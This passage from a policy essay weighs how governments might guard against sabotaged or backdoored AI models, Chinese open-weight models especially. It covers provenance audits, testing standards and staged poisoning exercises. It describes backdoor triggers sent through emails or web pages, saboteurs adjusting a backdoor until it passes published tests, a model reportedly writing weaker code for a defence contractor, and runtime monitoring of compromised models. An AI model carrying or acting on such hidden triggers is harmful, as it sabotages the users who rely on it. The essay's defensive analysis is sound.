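American law already allows such decisions. Remler, in Just Security, describes two precedents under a Commerce Department programme for foreign technology. In June 2024 the department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It judged the risk unacceptable, however well the product worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to users' computers. In January 2025 the department restricted a whole category of technology, connected vehicles,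 from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Remler thinks it could use the same powers to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to services run in China.

The comparison with Kaspersky is closer for some uses of AI than for others. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, but downloaded weights can run offline. The developer then can't alter them afterwards or collect data through them. However, an AI agent may have as much access to a computer as antivirus software does, and a saboteur could send it a trigger through an email or web page.

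A rule based on a model's origin also requires knowing that origin, which auditors often can't establish. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco's warning that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model was built from. The names of NVIDIA's Nemotron models rarely show which ones came from Qwen, and tests by Cisco and VAIL couldn't conclusively establish the history of any one model.

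Records help only if everybody in the chain keeps them. If nine out of ten publishers disclose which model they started from, a model three steps removed from the original has a complete record only about 73% of the time (0.9³). Someone who wanted to get around the rule would be among those who didn't disclose.

It isn't always clear which models count as Chinese, either. NVIDIA is an American company that has built models on Chinese weights. Remler cites the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5. An official would have to decide whether to restrict models based on the company, the weights or the training data, and each choice would ban a different set of models.

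Even a perfectly enforced rule about nationality would not stop several kinds of saboteur. Anyone can put poisoned text on the web, where developers in every country may collect it. A dishonest employee of an American company, or an intruder on its network, could also sabotage a model.

Remler thinks an outright ban would fail, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. A narrower restriction has a better chance. The government can require contractors who work on defence systems to declare which models they use, keep records and accept penalties for false statements. This would reduce the number of people in a position to sabotage those systems, which is useful because inspection can't rule sabotage out, but it wouldn't show that the remaining models are safe. Remler also warns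 that the line between critical and ordinary uses is unstable, because code that a model writes for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor.

### The same rules for every developer

Remler would put testing standards first and restrictions second. The standards would apply to all models, American or foreign, open or closed. NIST has no power to make its standards binding, but large buyers can require their suppliers to follow them. He gives the example of SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which defence contractors now have to follow as a condition of their contracts.

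He says testers can measure the presence of backdoors, along with susceptibility to jailbreaks and hijacking, and argues that a model that passed the standards "would be considered safe". This claims too much for backdoors. As a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks, and security teams may find the backdoor extremely hard to detect if they don't know what to look for. Microsoft gives a similar warning about the limits of its own scanner.

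A saboteur can also run a published test in private, change the backdoor until the model passes, and then release the weights. CAISI reduces this problem by keeping some of its tests secret, as it does with its hijacking benchmark, but a secret test is harder for outsiders to trust.

A standard could therefore use backdoor scans to reject models but not to certify them. If a scan finds a working trigger, anyone can confirm it by running the model, but a model that passes may still contain a backdoor the scan wasn't designed to catch.

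Banerjee and Aarne's proposals for the US government depend less on inspecting the finished model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne recommend four steps:

- Intelligence agencies would test the security of AI developers' infrastructure, while private security companies would try to poison their models.
- NIST would write voluntary security frameworks that cover a model's whole life, from development to use.
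- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies share information about threats.
- Government research agencies such as DARPA would start programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems that might be compromised.

The last two overlap with existing policy. In its Action Plan, the U.S. government had already called for an information-sharing centre and a DARPA programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust.

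The staged attacks seem the most valuable of the four, because the attackers know what they planted. If they poison a model 20 times and the developer catches 16, both sides have a measure of how well the defences work, at least against attacks of that kind. An auditor who scans a suspect model and finds nothing has no such measure. The exercises would also test the whole process, including data filters and access controls that could catch sabotage before it reaches the weights.

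NIST could use its frameworks to ask developers for things that outsiders can check, such as signed files, complete records of training data and random seeds chosen in a way that prevents tampering. Each would block certain kinds of saboteurs. Developers in any country could follow the same rules, so an honest Chinese company could earn trust, which a rule based on origin doesn't allow.

Voluntary standards mostly attract developers who have nothing to hide, and a malicious developer could fully comply with most of them and still choose data that plants a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that auditing data, auditing models and securing infrastructure are all significantly underdeveloped. They say the same of their fourth defence, which is to assume that a model may be compromised, monitor it while it runs and block harmful actions. This last defence has an important advantage for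 people who download weights. It requires nothing from the publisher, so a company can limit what an agent is allowed to do regardless of who trained it.

### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Many businesses would rather keep the models they have. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance wanted Congress to protect access to open-weight models because companies across many industries benefit from lower costs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also dismissed concerns about Chinese models and said people should use excellent open-source models.

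Defenders of open weights also argue that openness helps security, because outsiders can examine the weights and run them on their own machines. Even Remler partly agrees, writing in Just Security that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China and that nobody in Beijing can alter it through a remote service. But he thinks this is not enough, given how complex the models are.

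The defenders are right that open models are easier to check than closed ones. A customer of a closed model has only black-box access, which gives a saboteur the most protection, and the provider can change the model without telling anyone. Someone who has the weights can keep a fixed copy, compare it with other versions, watch its activations and let other people repeat the tests. Hirundo had the weights, so when it found that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for a US defence contractor, it could rule out hidden instructions on Alibaba's servers as the cause. CAISI also downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so its results apply to the weights that other people can download.

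But white-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor. The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden don't cover language models poisoned in the usual way, but nobody has a reliable method of finding backdoors in those models either. Most publishers of open weights also withhold the training data, code and random seed, which would help an auditor most. The argument from inspection is much stronger for the few models whose developers release all of these, such as Open-1B. A government could encourage inspection by favoring those models in its own purchases.

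Someone also has to test the models. Remler notes that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, which it did when it announced that it would host DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to assess their safety. Most customers are no better equipped to do this than the bank was.

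Governments could fill some of this gap. According to Remler, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. He estimates that CAISI could test Chinese models regularly, along with its other work, for $60 million a year. At that rate, the $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment would have funded all of this work for more than 80 years.
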